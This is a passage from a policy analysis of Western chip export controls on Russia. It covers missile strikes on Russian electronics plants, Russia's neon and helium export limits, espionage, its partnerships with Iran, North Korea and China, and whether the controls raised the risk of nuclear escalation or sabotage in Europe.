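A much heavier attack followed on 10 March 2026, with British-made Storm Shadow cruise missiles. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Missile Strike Destroys Main Production Facility at Kremniy El Plant* reports that analysts of satellite images counted at least five hits on building No. 4, one of the main production buildings. The regional governor said the attack killed six people and injured 42, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe (2026). Four days after the attack, Ukraine's General Staff said the plant had stopped operating and that it expected it to stay shut for about six months,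 according to RBC-Ukraine's *Strike on Bryansk plant could halt Iskander chip supply for six months* (2026). Defence Express, a Ukrainian military publication cited by Tsybulska, expected the repairs to take years.

Only the Ukrainian side has described the plant's condition since the strike. The pro-Ukrainian partisan group ATESH said production had stopped and the plant was in emergency recovery, according to Ukrinform's *Russian plant 'Kremniy El' still not resumed production after strike*. UNN's *After the strike on "Kremniy El" in Bryansk* reports the group's claim that Russia was urgently trying to restart the plant. Ukraine's General Staff said Ukraine had hit it again on the night of 7 July, according to the Ukrainian news site Glavnoe. Ukraine presumably would not have attacked again if it thought the plant was beyond repair.

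Ukraine then struck other electronics plants. A missile attack on one in Voronezh on 22 June killed at least five people, according to The Moscow Times' *Ukraine Strikes Electronics Plant in Voronezh, Killing At Least 5* (2026). The Ukrainian outlet Obozrevatel identified the plant as VZPP-Mikron, which belongs to Element, but the news agency UNN named a different chip company, VZPP-Sborka. On 23 October, a missile hit the Proton optoelectronics plant in Oryol, The Moscow Times' Russian service reported. On 7 November, another attack started a fire at a Proton plant. NV's *Fire breaks out at Russian electronics plant in Oryol after missile attack* (2026) identifies that plant as Proton-Electrotex, which may be a separate company.

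These attacks make it much harder to measure what the controls did to Russian chipmaking. Element went from a profit of 2 billion roubles in the first half of 2025 to a loss of 2.96 billion in the same period of 2026, a change of almost 5 billion. It attributed 1.9 billion roubles of damage to an "incident" at a production site. The date and the ownership of VZPP-Mikron make it plausible that this was the strike in Voronezh, in which case missiles could account for more than a third of the change. Miller's 2024 finding is better evidence about the controls than any financial result from 2026, because it came before the most destructive strikes.

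The missile strikes and export controls also reinforce each other. Tsybulska reports that the March attack destroyed German and Belarusian equipment as well as Soviet machines whose makers no longer exist. A factory in a country not subject to export controls could order replacements from abroad, but Kremniy El has to look for second-hand machines, Chinese substitutes or Russian ones. ZNTC already had a delivery contract for its 350-nanometre lithography machine, so Tsybulska goes too far in writing that Russia has never made such equipment. The machine is precise enough for Kremniy El's 500-nanometre products, though too crude to improve Mikron's production. It would replace only the lithography equipment, and the plant would still need clean rooms, other machines and engineers. The length of the stoppage will depend on both the missiles and the controls, and a before-and-after comparison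 of the plant's output cannot separate their effects.

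## Russia's retaliation by export bans, espionage and new partnerships

Russia had few ways to hurt the coalition's chip industry. Its most damaging economic response, cutting natural gas supplies to Europe, was retaliation for the financial sanctions and Europe's support for Ukraine. Its export limits on chipmaking gases came too late and covered too little of the market to stop production. It also stole documents, but its factories could barely use them. New partners helped it more, but mostly by supplying drones and shells that it would have wanted even if it could buy chips freely.

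### Export bans and the gas cut-off

On 8 March 2022 President Putin signed Decree No. 100, which let the government restrict trade in goods of its choosing. Two days later the government banned exports of more than 200 kinds of product until the end of the year, including telecommunications, medical, farm and electrical equipment. It called the ban a response to sanctions and a way to keep the Russian market stable. The second reason explains the list better. Coalition countries bought little of this equipment from Russia, so the ban did them little harm. It did keep scarce goods in Russia, since much of the equipment was foreign machinery that Russian firms could no longer easily replace.

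At the end of March, after the coalition had frozen much of Russia's foreign reserves, Putin ordered buyers in "unfriendly" countries to pay for gas through rouble accounts. Gazprom cut off Poland and Bulgaria in April when they refused. By early September it had also stopped gas flows through the Nord Stream 1 pipeline to Germany, blaming technical faults and sanctions. European governments spent hundreds of billions of euros protecting households and firms from the price rise, and Russia lost most of its largest gas market. The rouble demand had nothing to do with chips, so a state that denied a rival only chips would not necessarily face a response on this scale.

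### Why the neon limits did not stop chipmaking

Chip factories print most layers of a chip with deep ultraviolet lasers. An electric discharge inside the laser makes argon or krypton combine briefly with fluorine, and the resulting molecule emits light at 193 or 248 nanometres as it breaks up. Neon is the carrier gas and makes up about 96 to 97.5% of the mixture, according to SPIE's *Noble gases and the shock of war*. Operators replace the mixture regularly, so a factory needs a steady supply.

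Most neon is a by-product of making oxygen for steelworks. Ukraine inherited large Soviet steel plants and supplied about half of the world's neon in 2022, according to the US International Trade Commission briefing *Ukraine, Neon, and Semiconductors* (DeCarlo and Goodman, 2022). Ukraine's two main suppliers to American customers, Ingas and Cryoin, had stopped production by 11 March. The invasion therefore caused the neon shortage, more than two months before Russia restricted its own exports.

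From 30 May 2022, Russia required exporters to get state permission to sell neon and other noble gases abroad. Global Trade Alert's *Russian Federation* (2022) lists the rule as ending on 31 December. Vasily Shpak, the deputy trade minister, told Reuters that it would help Russia "rearrange those chains that have now been broken", in a report that Energy Bulletin republished. The state news agency TASS described the limits as aimed at "unfriendly" countries, according to Cooban and Pavlova in *Chipmakers brace for more trouble as Russia limits exports of rare gases*. Global Times reported that the Russian broadcaster RT called them a response to the EU's fifth sanctions package, which had banned exports of advanced semiconductors to Russia but also imports of Russian coal. The limits are the closest Russia came to responding directly to the chip controls, but they are only loosely connected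 to them.

RT also reported that Russia supplied up to 30% of the world's neon, which would have made the limits a serious threat. The industry minister, Denis Manturov, gave a very different figure that July. He put Russia's share of the neon market at 1%, according to Interfax's *Russia launches new neon production, ready to export purified inert gases* (2022), which gives 30% as Russia's share of inert gases in general. RT probably confused the two. Manturov was describing a new plant that he expected to make 70,000 cubic metres of neon a year, or 10% of world supply, which implies a world market of about 700,000. SPIE's figures for Ingas and Cryoin allow a check:

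(15,000 + 10,000) × 12 = 300,000 cubic metres a year
(20,000 + 15,000) × 12 = 420,000 cubic metres a year

That is 43–60% of 700,000, close to the usual estimate of Ukraine's share. Manturov's 1% therefore looks about right for purified neon. Russia had more of the raw gas, but it sold too little purified neon to withhold much. Less than two months after the limits began, Manturov was also inviting foreign customers to order from the new plant, which was inconsistent with an embargo.

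South Korean neon prices make it fairly easy to separate the effect of the war from that of Russia's export limits. A tonne of imported neon cost about $122,000 in January 2022 and $2.9 million in June, according to customs data reported by Abachy, a semiconductor trade site. The price had already reached $1.3 million in April, so it rose almost elevenfold before Russia limited exports and then a little more than doubled by June. The second rise may also owe little to the limits, because Russia had supplied only 5% of South Korea's neon and Ukraine 23%, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Despite the Russia-Ukraine Conflict, the Impact on Korean Semiconductors is 'Minimal'*. South Korea was more exposed on krypton, with 17% from Russia and 31% from Ukraine.

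Neon prices had already jumped after Russia seized Crimea in 2014, though estimates of the increase range from 60% (SPIE) to over 600% (DeCarlo and Goodman). Ukrainian trade data, which combine neon with krypton and xenon, show the average export price more than tripling between 2014 and 2015. Some chipmakers then built up stocks or found other suppliers, and China added a lot of capacity. By 2022, ASML reportedly got only 20% of its neon from Russia and Ukraine.

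Preparation mattered because a chipmaker can take three to 18 months to approve a new source of gas. Laser makers also cut neon consumption by 25 to 70% by adjusting software and processes, according to SPIE. The South Korean memory maker SK Hynix started using Korean neon in April 2022, and within months it made up 40% of the company's supply, according to KED Global's *SK Hynix hikes use of locally produced neon gas for chip manufacture*. The company announced a recycling process two years later.

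Factories could also afford the price. DeCarlo and Goodman put the whole US market for these laser gases at about $40 million a year. If every buyer had paid 20 times as much, the total would have been $800 million, in an industry with sales of more than $200 billion. Long-term contracts also protected many buyers from the full rise. In South Korea the price later fell from 30 million won for 47 litres to 5 million, according to The Elec, a Korean electronics publication. It attributes the fall to Chinese and local suppliers and to a slump in chip demand unrelated to Russia.

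### Helium in 2026

Russia used the same decree again in April 2026. Until the end of 2027, exporters need government permission to send helium outside the Eurasian Economic Union, according to Interfax's *Russian govt brings in temporary authorization procedure for helium exports* (2026). Chip factories use helium to cool wafers and find leaks, and they have no good substitute for it.

The timing suggests that Russia's helium limits were not retaliation for the chip controls. In March the war with Iran had shut three helium plants in Qatar and cut world supply by about 30%, according to China Economic Review's *China bans helium exports amid global shortage* (2026). Russian officials said they wanted to protect domestic supply, The Moscow Times reported, and any producer might do that in a shortage. Russia makes only about 8% of the world's helium, and Europe had already stopped buying Russian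 helium, according to Guancha, a Chinese news site. The limits could still raise the price Europeans pay other suppliers. They also hurt China, a partner of Russia and one of the largest importers of helium. China banned its own helium exports in July to guard against shortages caused partly by the Russian controls.

### The engineer who worked for ASML and NXP

On 10 July 2025 a court in Rotterdam sentenced a Russian engineer, German Aksenov, to three years in prison for computer intrusion and for giving Russia technical assistance in breach of sanctions. Aksenov had worked for ASML and the Dutch chipmaker NXP. Between January 2023 and August 2024 he sent files about setting up chip production lines to contacts in Russia through Signal, Telegram and Google Drive, according to WorldECR's *Netherlands sentences engineer in landmark sanctions case* (2025). He denied the charges. Prosecutors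 had asked for four years, but the court could not establish that anyone had paid him, according to AFP's *Dutch court jails 'chip spy' Russian for three years* (2025). The court acquitted him of carrying files to Russia on USB sticks, according to Duane Morris' *Netherlands* (2025).

The most detailed description of the files comes from the newspaper NRC, writing before the verdict. Investigators found 105 internal ASML documents and 88 files related to TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russian spy infiltrates ASML and NXP to steal technical data*. They included manuals and presentations that could help set up a basic 28-nanometre production line, but no complete blueprints for a machine or a factory. Prosecutors said the data went to someone at the Innovative Engineering Center, a Russian organisation, and was used to set up a chip factory. The Dutch intelligence service reported that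 the defendant had been in contact with the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, according to the Dutch technology magazine Computable.

The court held that the files mattered even though they were out of date, because they could be very valuable to a country with much less knowledge. That is fair as a legal point, and a production manual can save engineers months of trial and error, but a 28-nanometre line also needs far better lithography machines than any Russia is known to run. In 2022 Aksenov asked for a quote on a used machine for depositing thin films on wafers and later changed the delivery address from Germany to Israel, but the machine never arrived.

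The documents might be more useful for equipment that Russia already has. Aksenov once worked for Mapper, a Dutch lithography company that went bankrupt in 2018. Mapper's former Russian subsidiary still makes chips with ASML equipment and now belongs to a maker of drones and thermal cameras, according to The Insider's *Dutch court jails Russian engineer for 3 years over tech espionage*. A plant like that, without help from ASML's engineers, would benefit from good manuals, though nobody has shown that it received any.

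The controls probably did not start the theft. In December 2020, more than a year before the invasion, Aksenov opened restricted ASML files that he did not need, according to NRC. But the transfers that the court punished all came after TSMC had stopped serving Russian customers, when such knowledge was worth more to Russia.

Other known cases mostly concern goods, like the smuggling network that ran through Estonia. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service (2026) writes that the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, helps to identify what the arms industry needs and who can supply it. It adds that procurement officers sometimes inflate prices to benefit themselves, for example to fund a comfortable stay in Hong Kong. Some of the extra money Russia pays for foreign parts may therefore go to its own officials. A US indictment in November 2026 accuses a Russian man of spying on employees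 of a Californian technology firm, but prosecutors say the motive was the firm's help to Ukraine (Joshua Rhett Miller, 2026, *Russian Accused of Surveilling US Tech Company Over Its Support of Ukraine*).

The Dutch case seems to have done little harm to ASML and NXP. A lawyer quoted by WorldECR knew of no earlier Dutch case about sending such instructions abroad digitally. But this kind of theft is hard to detect, so the number of convictions is a poor guide to how much Russia has taken.

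### Iranian drones and North Korean shells

Russia probably adopted Iran's Shahed drone in the autumn of 2022 because it had fired a large part of its missile stock and wanted a cheap weapon that could fly hundreds of kilometres. The design also suits a country under export controls, whether or not that influenced Russia's choice. Iran had spent decades under sanctions, and its engineers built the drone from commercial parts that traders can get almost anywhere, which makes it hard for chip controls to stop.

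Russia no longer depends on Iran for drone deliveries. While Iran was at war with the United States and Israel in 2026, newly built drones from Alabuga kept coming down in Ukraine.

North Korea mainly supplied ammunition. In October 2023 the White House said that North Korea had sent Russia more than 1,000 containers of military equipment and munitions. An ordinary artillery shell needs little or no electronics, so these deliveries eased a shortage that the chip controls had not caused. North Korean ballistic missiles contain foreign chips, so when Russia buys one, it gets chips that North Korea's buyers have already smuggled.

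These two partnerships did far more harm than the neon limits, mostly to Ukraine but also to coalition members in Asia. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea, and in June the two countries signed a mutual defence treaty. South Korea and Japan now face a North Korea with closer ties to Russia and less outside scrutiny. The chip controls were at most a small part of the cause. Sanctions as a whole probably mattered more, because a government that had already lost most of its Western trade had less to lose by breaking a UN arms embargo.

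### Dependence on China and Beijing's leverage

China was the only partner that could replace the coalition as a supplier of technology. *China Tightens Export Controls on Drone Parts Used by Russia* (The Moscow Times, 2026) cites Bloomberg's sources as saying that Russia got nearly 90% of its sanctioned technology from China by the spring of 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. In trade data, mainland China's share of priority goods held steady at about 75%. Bloomberg's figure may cover other goods or include Hong Kong, so the two do not necessarily conflict. The rise from 80% is hard to check because Bloomberg's figure comes from unpublished data.

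On either figure, Beijing could deny Russia chips, which the coalition has failed to do. Russia seems to hold no large reserve of chips for its drones, so a determined Chinese crackdown on traders in Shenzhen and Hong Kong could slow Russian drone factories within months. Chinese companies already use their position to charge Russia high prices, but it is less certain that the Chinese government could use it to change Russian policy. Beijing does not want Russia to lose the war, and Moscow knows this, so Moscow would find it hard to believe a threat to cut off its arms industry. A threat to restrict supplies partially or temporarily would be more credible.

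China's new drone rules are the nearest it has come to one. China announced them on 19 October 2026, and they took effect on 18 November, the day Putin arrived in Shenzhen for talks with Xi and Trump. Exporters need a licence for certain drone engines, radio modules, speed controllers and electric motors. The thresholds include aircraft engines of more than 16 kilowatts and turbojets with at least 400 newtons of thrust (Chen Qingrui, *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance*, 2026). The Shahed's piston engine produces about 50 horsepower, or 37 kilowatts, well above the limit. Vlasiuk, the Ukrainian sanctions commissioner, also said that engines for the Geran drones were on the list (Vivdych, *Licensed, not banned*, 2026).

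Vlasiuk thanked China for the rules, but they do not single out Russia. The Chinese commerce ministry cited national security, non-proliferation and changes in drone technology, and said it would approve applications that met its requirements. It also made exports of some less capable drones easier. Beijing had named a specific country in August, when it ordered strict case-by-case review of drone exports to the United States, according to Xinhua's *China strengthens export controls on drone-related dual-use items to U.S.* (2026).

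Leaving out a name may be useful to Beijing, because officials can delay or refuse a licence for a Russian buyer without announcing a change of policy, but they can also approve every application. China has required licences for some drone engines since 2023, yet Russia's newest jet drone still got its engine, or the parts for it, from China. Vlasiuk said the new rules do not cover some critical components. It is too early to see the rules' effect in recovered drones, but the dates on Chinese parts in drones that Russia builds in 2027 will be better evidence of it than the wording of the notice.

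## Whether the cut-off raised the risk of a wider war

Russia's trade measures and spying did the coalition little harm. Its nuclear threats and its sabotage in Europe are more dangerous, and either could in principle be a response to the chip controls. Since 2022 Putin has put his nuclear forces on alert, suspended the last nuclear arms treaty with the United States and loosened Russia's published conditions for using nuclear weapons. European governments accuse Russian intelligence of arranging arson and attempted murder on their territory. The timing of these acts, and the reasons Russian officials gave for them, suggest that they were mostly responses to Western military help for Ukraine. Officials often complained about sanctions, but they never cited chips as a reason for a nuclear step.

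### The nuclear alert of 27 February 2022

On the fourth day of the invasion, Putin ordered a special regime of combat duty for Russia's deterrence forces, which include its nuclear weapons. News reports differ on the reason he gave. TASS's *Putin orders "special service regime" in Russia’s deterrence force* quotes him complaining of aggressive statements by top officials in NATO's leading countries and giving the order "for this reason". It reports his remark about "illegitimate sanctions" as a separate addition. CBS News' *Putin puts Russia's nuclear forces on alert as fighting in Ukraine continues* and Fiorenza, Roque and Wasserbly's *Ukraine conflict* give both the sanctions and the statements as reasons.

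The last two reports quote Putin's sentence in full. He said that Western countries "aren't only" taking unfriendly economic actions, but that NATO officials had also made aggressive statements. He apparently mentioned the sanctions first, then the statements, and then gave the order. The sanctions were part of his complaint, but his wording puts more weight on the statements.

Putin explained the alert again on 5 March, in a talk with Aeroflot pilots and cabin crew. According to the Kremlin's *Meeting with female aircrew members of Russian airlines* (2022), he said that the British foreign secretary had "blurted out" that NATO could get involved in the conflict, and that Russia immediately had to put its forces on high alert. He did not give sanctions as a reason. Blaming a British minister made the alert look like self-defence, so his explanation may not be the whole truth. But if he had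 wanted to frighten Western governments into lifting the sanctions, this was an obvious chance to link the alert to them.

In the three days before the nuclear alert, the United States announced the chip controls and Germany agreed to arm Ukraine. DW's *Putin puts nuclear 'deterrence' forces on alert* (2022) reports that Western leaders also agreed, after the chip controls were announced on 24 February, to freeze Putin's personal assets and cut some Russian banks off from SWIFT, the international payments system. The chip controls were the least likely of these measures to provoke a quick reaction. Financial sanctions can start a bank run within hours, but Russian companies had stocked up on chips in late 2021 and could expect to manage for weeks or months.

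The alert was also fairly modest. According to Interfax's *Strategic Missile Forces, Northern, Pacific fleets, long-range aviation put on high alert* (2022), the Defence Ministry said duty shifts at the command posts of the missile forces, two fleets and the long-range bombers had begun enhanced combat duty. The Institute for the Study of War's *Ukraine Conflict Update 12* (2022) judged this was probably the second of four alert levels, and the highest in peacetime.

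### Officials who compared sanctions to war

At the same meeting with aircrew, Putin said that the sanctions "are like a war", which many news agencies translated as "akin to a declaration of war". He went on to say, "Thankfully, it has not got to that yet", but this received less attention. He then said that if any country helped to impose a no-fly zone over Ukraine, Russia would consider it a participant in the fighting "that very second". So he threatened a military response to a no-fly zone but only complained about the sanctions.

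Dmitry Medvedev, a former president and Putin's deputy on the Security Council, went much further. The day before the alert, he said Russia might answer sanctions by leaving New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Russian official issues stark threats to the West*. He also suggested cutting diplomatic ties and freezing Western assets. On 1 March, after the French finance minister spoke of all-out economic war on Russia, Medvedev tweeted that economic wars had often turned into real ones, BreakingNews.ie reported.

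In April 2022 Medvedev wrote that sanctions could count as an act of aggression, which would give Russia a right to self-defence, according to TASS. Tyshchenko (2022) points out in *Medvedev calls sanctions an act of aggression* that he had earlier listed such aggression among the possible grounds for using nuclear weapons. AP reported that on 30 June he told a legal forum that sanctions might "under certain circumstances" be a casus belli, a cause for war.

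These remarks link sanctions to nuclear war more directly than anything Putin said. They are weak evidence of what Russia would do, because Medvedev does not command the nuclear forces and the government took up few of his suggestions. The government trapped foreign investors' money in Russia, as he had suggested, but it kept its embassies open and stayed in New START for another year. The foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, sounded calmer. In May 2022 he accused the West of "total hybrid war" but said that Russia was used to sanctions and had done everything to avoid a direct confrontation, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe (2022).

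The timing of Medvedev's threats leaves some room for doubt. Most of them fall between March and July 2022, the only months when the export controls are known to have cut Russia's imports of priority goods sharply. But he started making them before any shortage could have begun. And in July, with imports still low, Russia signed an agreement that let Ukraine ship grain across the Black Sea, which is hard to reconcile with preparing for a wider war.

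### Later nuclear steps and what came before them

Janes, a defence intelligence company, sees several Russian steps in 2023 and 2024, including the suspension of New START and the stationing of nuclear weapons in Belarus, as a sign that Russia will rely more on nuclear threats for political pressure. All of the main nuclear signals came soon after events in the war other than the chip cut-off.

| Date | Russian signal | What had just happened | Main reason Russia gave |
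|---|---|---|---|
| 27 February 2022 | Nuclear forces on alert | Chip controls, financial sanctions, German decision to arm Ukraine | Statements by NATO officials |
| 21 September 2022 | Putin threatens to use all available means and says he is not bluffing | Ukrainian breakthrough in the Kharkiv region | Alleged nuclear threats by NATO officials and danger to Russian territory |
| 21 February 2023 | Suspension of New START | Western decisions to send tanks | Alleged Western help for Ukrainian strikes on Russian bomber bases |
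| March to June 2023 | Nuclear weapons for Belarus | British decision to send tank shells containing depleted uranium | The British shells and American nuclear weapons in Europe |
| 19 November 2024 | New nuclear doctrine | Reported US permission for long-range strikes into Russia | New military threats |

The chip rules fit this sequence poorly. The United States extended its country-wide rule to every type of integrated circuit in February 2023, days after Putin had suspended New START. Sanctions unrelated to chips did obstruct the treaty in one practical way. In August 2022 Russia stopped American inspections of its nuclear sites, complaining that Western visa and flight restrictions kept its own inspectors out of the United States. In September 2025, with the chip controls still in force, Putin offered to keep to the treaty's main terms for a year after it expired, as TASS's *Russia prepared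 for threats, New START treaty* reports.

Russia's 2020 nuclear doctrine allowed a nuclear response to a conventional attack only if the attack threatened "the very existence of the state". The 2024 version requires only a "critical threat" to sovereignty or territorial integrity, according to *Russia Revises Nuclear Use Doctrine* (Kimball, 2024). It appeared days after reports of the decision to permit long-range strikes, but Putin had announced the main changes on 25 September, and they came out of a yearlong review, according to *Putin Previews Changes To Nuclear Policy* (Liang and Mutalov, 2024). The strike decision can therefore explain the publication date at most. The American chip rule of August 2024 also came too late to have started the review.

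*Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024), in the Russian Foreign Ministry's official English text, lists ten military risks that nuclear deterrence is meant to counter and five conditions that could lead to nuclear use. None of them mentions sanctions, trade restrictions or the denial of technology to Russia. Medvedev called sanctions aggression, but the doctrine allows a nuclear response to aggression only when the aggressor uses weapons.

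The risk in the doctrine that most resembles an embargo is that an adversary might isolate part of Russia's territory by blocking vital transport links. This probably refers to Kaliningrad, a Russian region between Poland and Lithuania. In June 2022 Lithuania stopped trains from carrying EU-sanctioned steel and other goods across its territory to Kaliningrad. The secretary of Russia's Security Council threatened a response that ordinary Lithuanians would feel, and the next month the European Commission said that the rail traffic could continue within limits. A trade ban did lead to a specific threat against a NATO member, but Moscow was angry about the obstruction of traffic between two parts of Russia, which a ban on chip sales does not cause.

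Russia's published nuclear doctrine does not commit it to act, and one of the doctrine's principles is uncertainty about when Russia might use nuclear weapons. The document is therefore better evidence of what Russia wanted other governments to fear than of what it would do. *Russia Changes Its Nuclear Doctrine*, from the Polish foreign policy institute PISM, describes it as an attempt to scare NATO states out of supporting Ukraine. The Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Updates Nuclear Doctrine, Lowering Threshold for Use of Nuclear Weapons* likewise connects it with long-range weapons and the possible arrival of NATO troops in Ukraine. The doctrine does not mention economic strangulation, though Moscow could easily have added a vague line about it if it had also wanted to scare the coalition out of its export controls.

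### Sabotage in Europe

Russia has carried out very few of its nuclear threats, but it has escalated its covert attacks in Europe. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, built a database of attacks and plots with physical effects, requiring at least three credible sources for Russian involvement. CSIS's *Russia’s Shadow War Against the West* reports 3 attacks in 2022, 12 in 2023 and 34 in 2024. Transport and government targets each made up about 27% of the total, and critical infrastructure and industry about 21% each. The most common weapons were explosives and incendiaries.

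In the most dangerous plot, electric massagers containing a magnesium-based substance caught fire at DHL parcel hubs in Germany, Britain and Poland in July 2024. A Polish prosecutor concluded that the senders were testing a route for parcels to the United States and Canada. German police found that the firefighting systems on most planes would have struggled to put out such a fire. According to *Testing the waters* (2025), by the conflict-data organisation ACLED, US officials reportedly used back channels to dissuade Russia from sending more.

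Other researchers' totals differ widely because they require different amounts of proof. The International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) in London counted 33 incidents in 2024 (Edwards and Seidenstein 2025, *The Scale of Russian Sabotage Operations Against Europe's Critical Infrastructure*, as reported in UNN 2025, *Russia has intensified hybrid attacks on European infrastructure since 2022*), almost four times as many as in 2023 (bne IntelliNews 2026, *Russian sabotage operations in Europe almost quadrupled in 2024, IISS says*). The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) in The Hague counts only operations it can confidently attribute to Russia. Its *More of the Same. Russia's Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026) added 41 incidents, some of them old ones that had only now come to light. The Moscow Times (2026) gives the new total and a much larger German figure.

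| Source | What it counts | Number |
|---|---|---|
| CSIS | Physical attacks and plots with at least three credible sources | 49 from 2022 to 2024 |
| Edwards and Seidenstein | Sabotage incidents in Europe | 33 in 2024, 11 in the part of 2025 covered |
| ACLED | Events in which at least one credible source suspects Russia | 190 from January 2022 to April 2025 |
| ICCT | Planned or completed operations confidently attributed to Russia | 151 from February 2022 to February 2026 |
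| German security agencies | Suspected sabotage attempts in Germany alone | 320 in 2025 |

The sabotage campaign has continued to grow. An IISS paper found that sabotage incidents rose by 16% in the 12 months to September 2026, with Germany and Poland the main targets, according to The Insider's *Russian acts of sabotage in Europe up 16% over the past year* (2026). In August 2026, someone tried to attack a Ukrainian transport plane with a drone at Leipzig/Halle Airport. The risk firm Dragonfly reports a 62% rise in what it calls hybrid attacks, a broader category that includes spying and assassination attempts, according to Cole's *Russian sabotage & cyber attacks hit all time high* (2026).

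Some of these incidents may have had nothing to do with Russia. European officials suspected Moscow when explosions wrecked the Nord Stream gas pipelines in September 2022, but later evidence pointed to a Ukrainian operation. CSIS describes an explosion at a BAE Systems weapons plant in Wales as part of the pattern, but adds that the company's own investigation found no sign of sabotage. ACLED noted in May 2025 that investigators had not yet proved intent in any of the recent Baltic Sea cable incidents. Lavrov denies that Russia is waging a hybrid war.

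### What the targets say about the motive

Researchers mostly explain the sabotage as punishment for helping Ukraine, or as an attempt to stop that help. Edwards and Seidenstein write that Russia wants to destabilise European governments, undermine public support for Ukraine and weaken NATO's and the EU's ability to respond. The new IISS paper says that attacks on railways, energy networks and defence companies serve to weaken European support for Ukraine, according to The News International's *Europe facing growing Russian sabotage threat as attacks surge, report warns* (2026). ACLED also names EU sanctions as a reason for Russian retribution, but gives them much less attention than military aid.

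The choice of targets supports this explanation. CSIS names arms makers including Rheinmetall, Diehl and BAE Systems, all of which supplied Ukraine, but no chipmakers. In November 2026, Britain's Defence Ministry and domestic spy agency warned companies that support Ukraine's military about sabotage.

Hungary had to apply the same EU export bans as Germany but gave Ukraine no significant military aid, so it offers a rough test of whether the bans played a part in the attacks. CSIS recorded no attacks there. This evidence is only suggestive, because ACLED's looser count does include Hungary and Moscow had other reasons to spare a friendly government. If Russia were taking revenge over chips, the Netherlands, home of ASML and NXP, would be a natural target. But ACLED groups it with 17 other countries that had 57 events between them, while Germany alone had 39.

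The timing also suggests that the chip controls were not the main cause. In ACLED's data, suspected Russian activity jumped in late 2022, after Ukraine had routed the Russian army near Kharkiv and forced it out of Kherson city. It was fairly low in 2023, even though the coalition greatly extended its chip controls that year, and peaked in late 2024 and early 2025. By March 2025 it had fallen, as the new Trump administration made overtures to Moscow. All the export bans were still in force, but American enforcement had begun to weaken, so the decline does not rule out a small role for sanctions.

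Whatever its motive, Russia's sabotage campaign in Europe could still start a wider war by accident. Russian officers carried out 64% of hybrid incidents in Europe before 2022 but fewer than one in ten since 2024, according to Dragonfly. European governments had expelled about half of the Russian spies working under diplomatic cover, so Moscow turned to criminals and people it recruited online. Amateurs are easier to disown but more likely to kill someone by mistake. CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues that this growing risk of accidental escalation is more dangerous than the limited damage the sabotage has done so far. CSIS recommends heavier sanctions to stop the attacks, so its researchers evidently expect sanctions to restrain Russia more than they provoke it.

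### Why the absence of an attack on NATO proves little

There is little sign that the chip controls caused any of this. But Russia's restraint does not show that a tight chip embargo would be safe.

Russia had strong reasons not to attack NATO whatever happened to its chip supply. Most of its army was tied down in Ukraine, and an attack on one NATO member could have brought in all the others, including three nuclear powers. Russia also had time to prepare for sanctions. *Russia Invades Ukraine* (2022), in the American Journal of International Law, records that the United States and its allies threatened them before the invasion. A country that had not yet gone to war, or that was surprised by a cut-off, might react differently.

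A single case without an attack would also be weak evidence even if the controls had been tight. Suppose that a tight embargo gave Russia a 20% chance of attacking a NATO country. No attack would still follow 80% of the time. If the true chance were only 2%, no attack would follow 98% of the time. Seeing no attack therefore favours the lower estimate by a small factor:

0.98 ÷ 0.80 ≈ 1.2

Someone who had thought the two estimates equally likely should now give the lower one a probability of about 55%. Even 55% is too high, because Russia never faced a tight embargo. By 2023 it was probably getting about as many chips as before the war, at about twice the price, so its leaders never had to decide what to do if the missile factories ran out of chips.

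### Whether slow and leaky controls are safer

Leaks in the export controls may be one reason for Russia's restraint. A complete embargo on something a country cannot make gives its leaders a deadline to find another source, give in or take what they need by force. Russia faced no such deadline because its stockpile, and then new traders, kept its arms factories supplied. Buying chips from Hong Kong middlemen at inflated prices was plainly a better option for Russia than fighting NATO.

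Some scholarship on trade and war supports this argument. In *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), the political scientist Dale Copeland argues that the risk of war depends on how leaders expect their trade to develop. A country that depends on imports has good reason to keep the peace as long as it expects them to continue. If it expects to lose them, it has reason to fight while it is still strong. Russian officials had reason to be pessimistic about chip imports in March 2022, but much less reason by the end of the year.

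One reply is that the coalition did not plan a gradual cut-off. American officials applied a policy of denial from the first day, but Russian stocks and foreign traders reduced its effect. If a slow cut-off helps prevent a wider war, a government repeating the policy could announce strict controls and phase them in over several years. But if leakage is what prevents a wider war, each smuggling route the coalition closes makes the controls more dangerous as well as more effective.

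The Russian case cannot fully separate the effects of strictness from those of speed, but the controls on chipmaking equipment provide some evidence. They probably held better than the controls on chips, their effects are slow, and Russia did not cite them in any later nuclear signal. This is only mildly encouraging for strict but slow controls, because Russia did not need new chip factories to fight this war.

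Gradual economic pressure can also provoke a war. Copeland's theory predicts that leaders who expect their country to fall further behind every year may decide it is better to fight now. The historian Nicholas Mulder argues in *The Economic Weapon* (2022) that the threat of sanctions in the 1930s encouraged Germany, Italy and Japan to seek self-sufficiency, partly by conquering territory with the resources they lacked.

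Leaky controls can also tighten suddenly. If Beijing shut down the traders, Russia could soon face the kind of deadline it has avoided since 2022. Its quarrel would then be partly with China, which it can hardly risk antagonising, but it might still try to win the war in Ukraine faster by more dangerous means.

### The oil embargo on Japan in 1941

The best-known case of an embargo that came before a wider war is the American cut-off of oil to Japan. Like Russia in 2022, Japan was already at war, in its case with China. In July 1941 it moved troops into southern Indochina, and President Roosevelt froze Japanese assets in the United States. American officials then refused to release money for oil, which turned the freeze into a full embargo. Britain and the Dutch East Indies also cut Japan off. Japan had been getting about 80% of its oil from the United States, and its stocks would last perhaps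 two years. In September its leaders set a deadline of early October for diplomacy to succeed. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December.

The American oil embargo may have affected the date of Japan's attack more than its decision to expand, since Japan had already been considering a move south. But the embargo put Japan's leaders under a kind of pressure that Russia's never felt, because their navy burned some of its oil reserve every day and waiting made them weaker. Smuggling could not have replaced the lost oil, because a fleet needs it by the tanker load, whereas a van could carry all the German transistors that Russia needs for a year of drone production.

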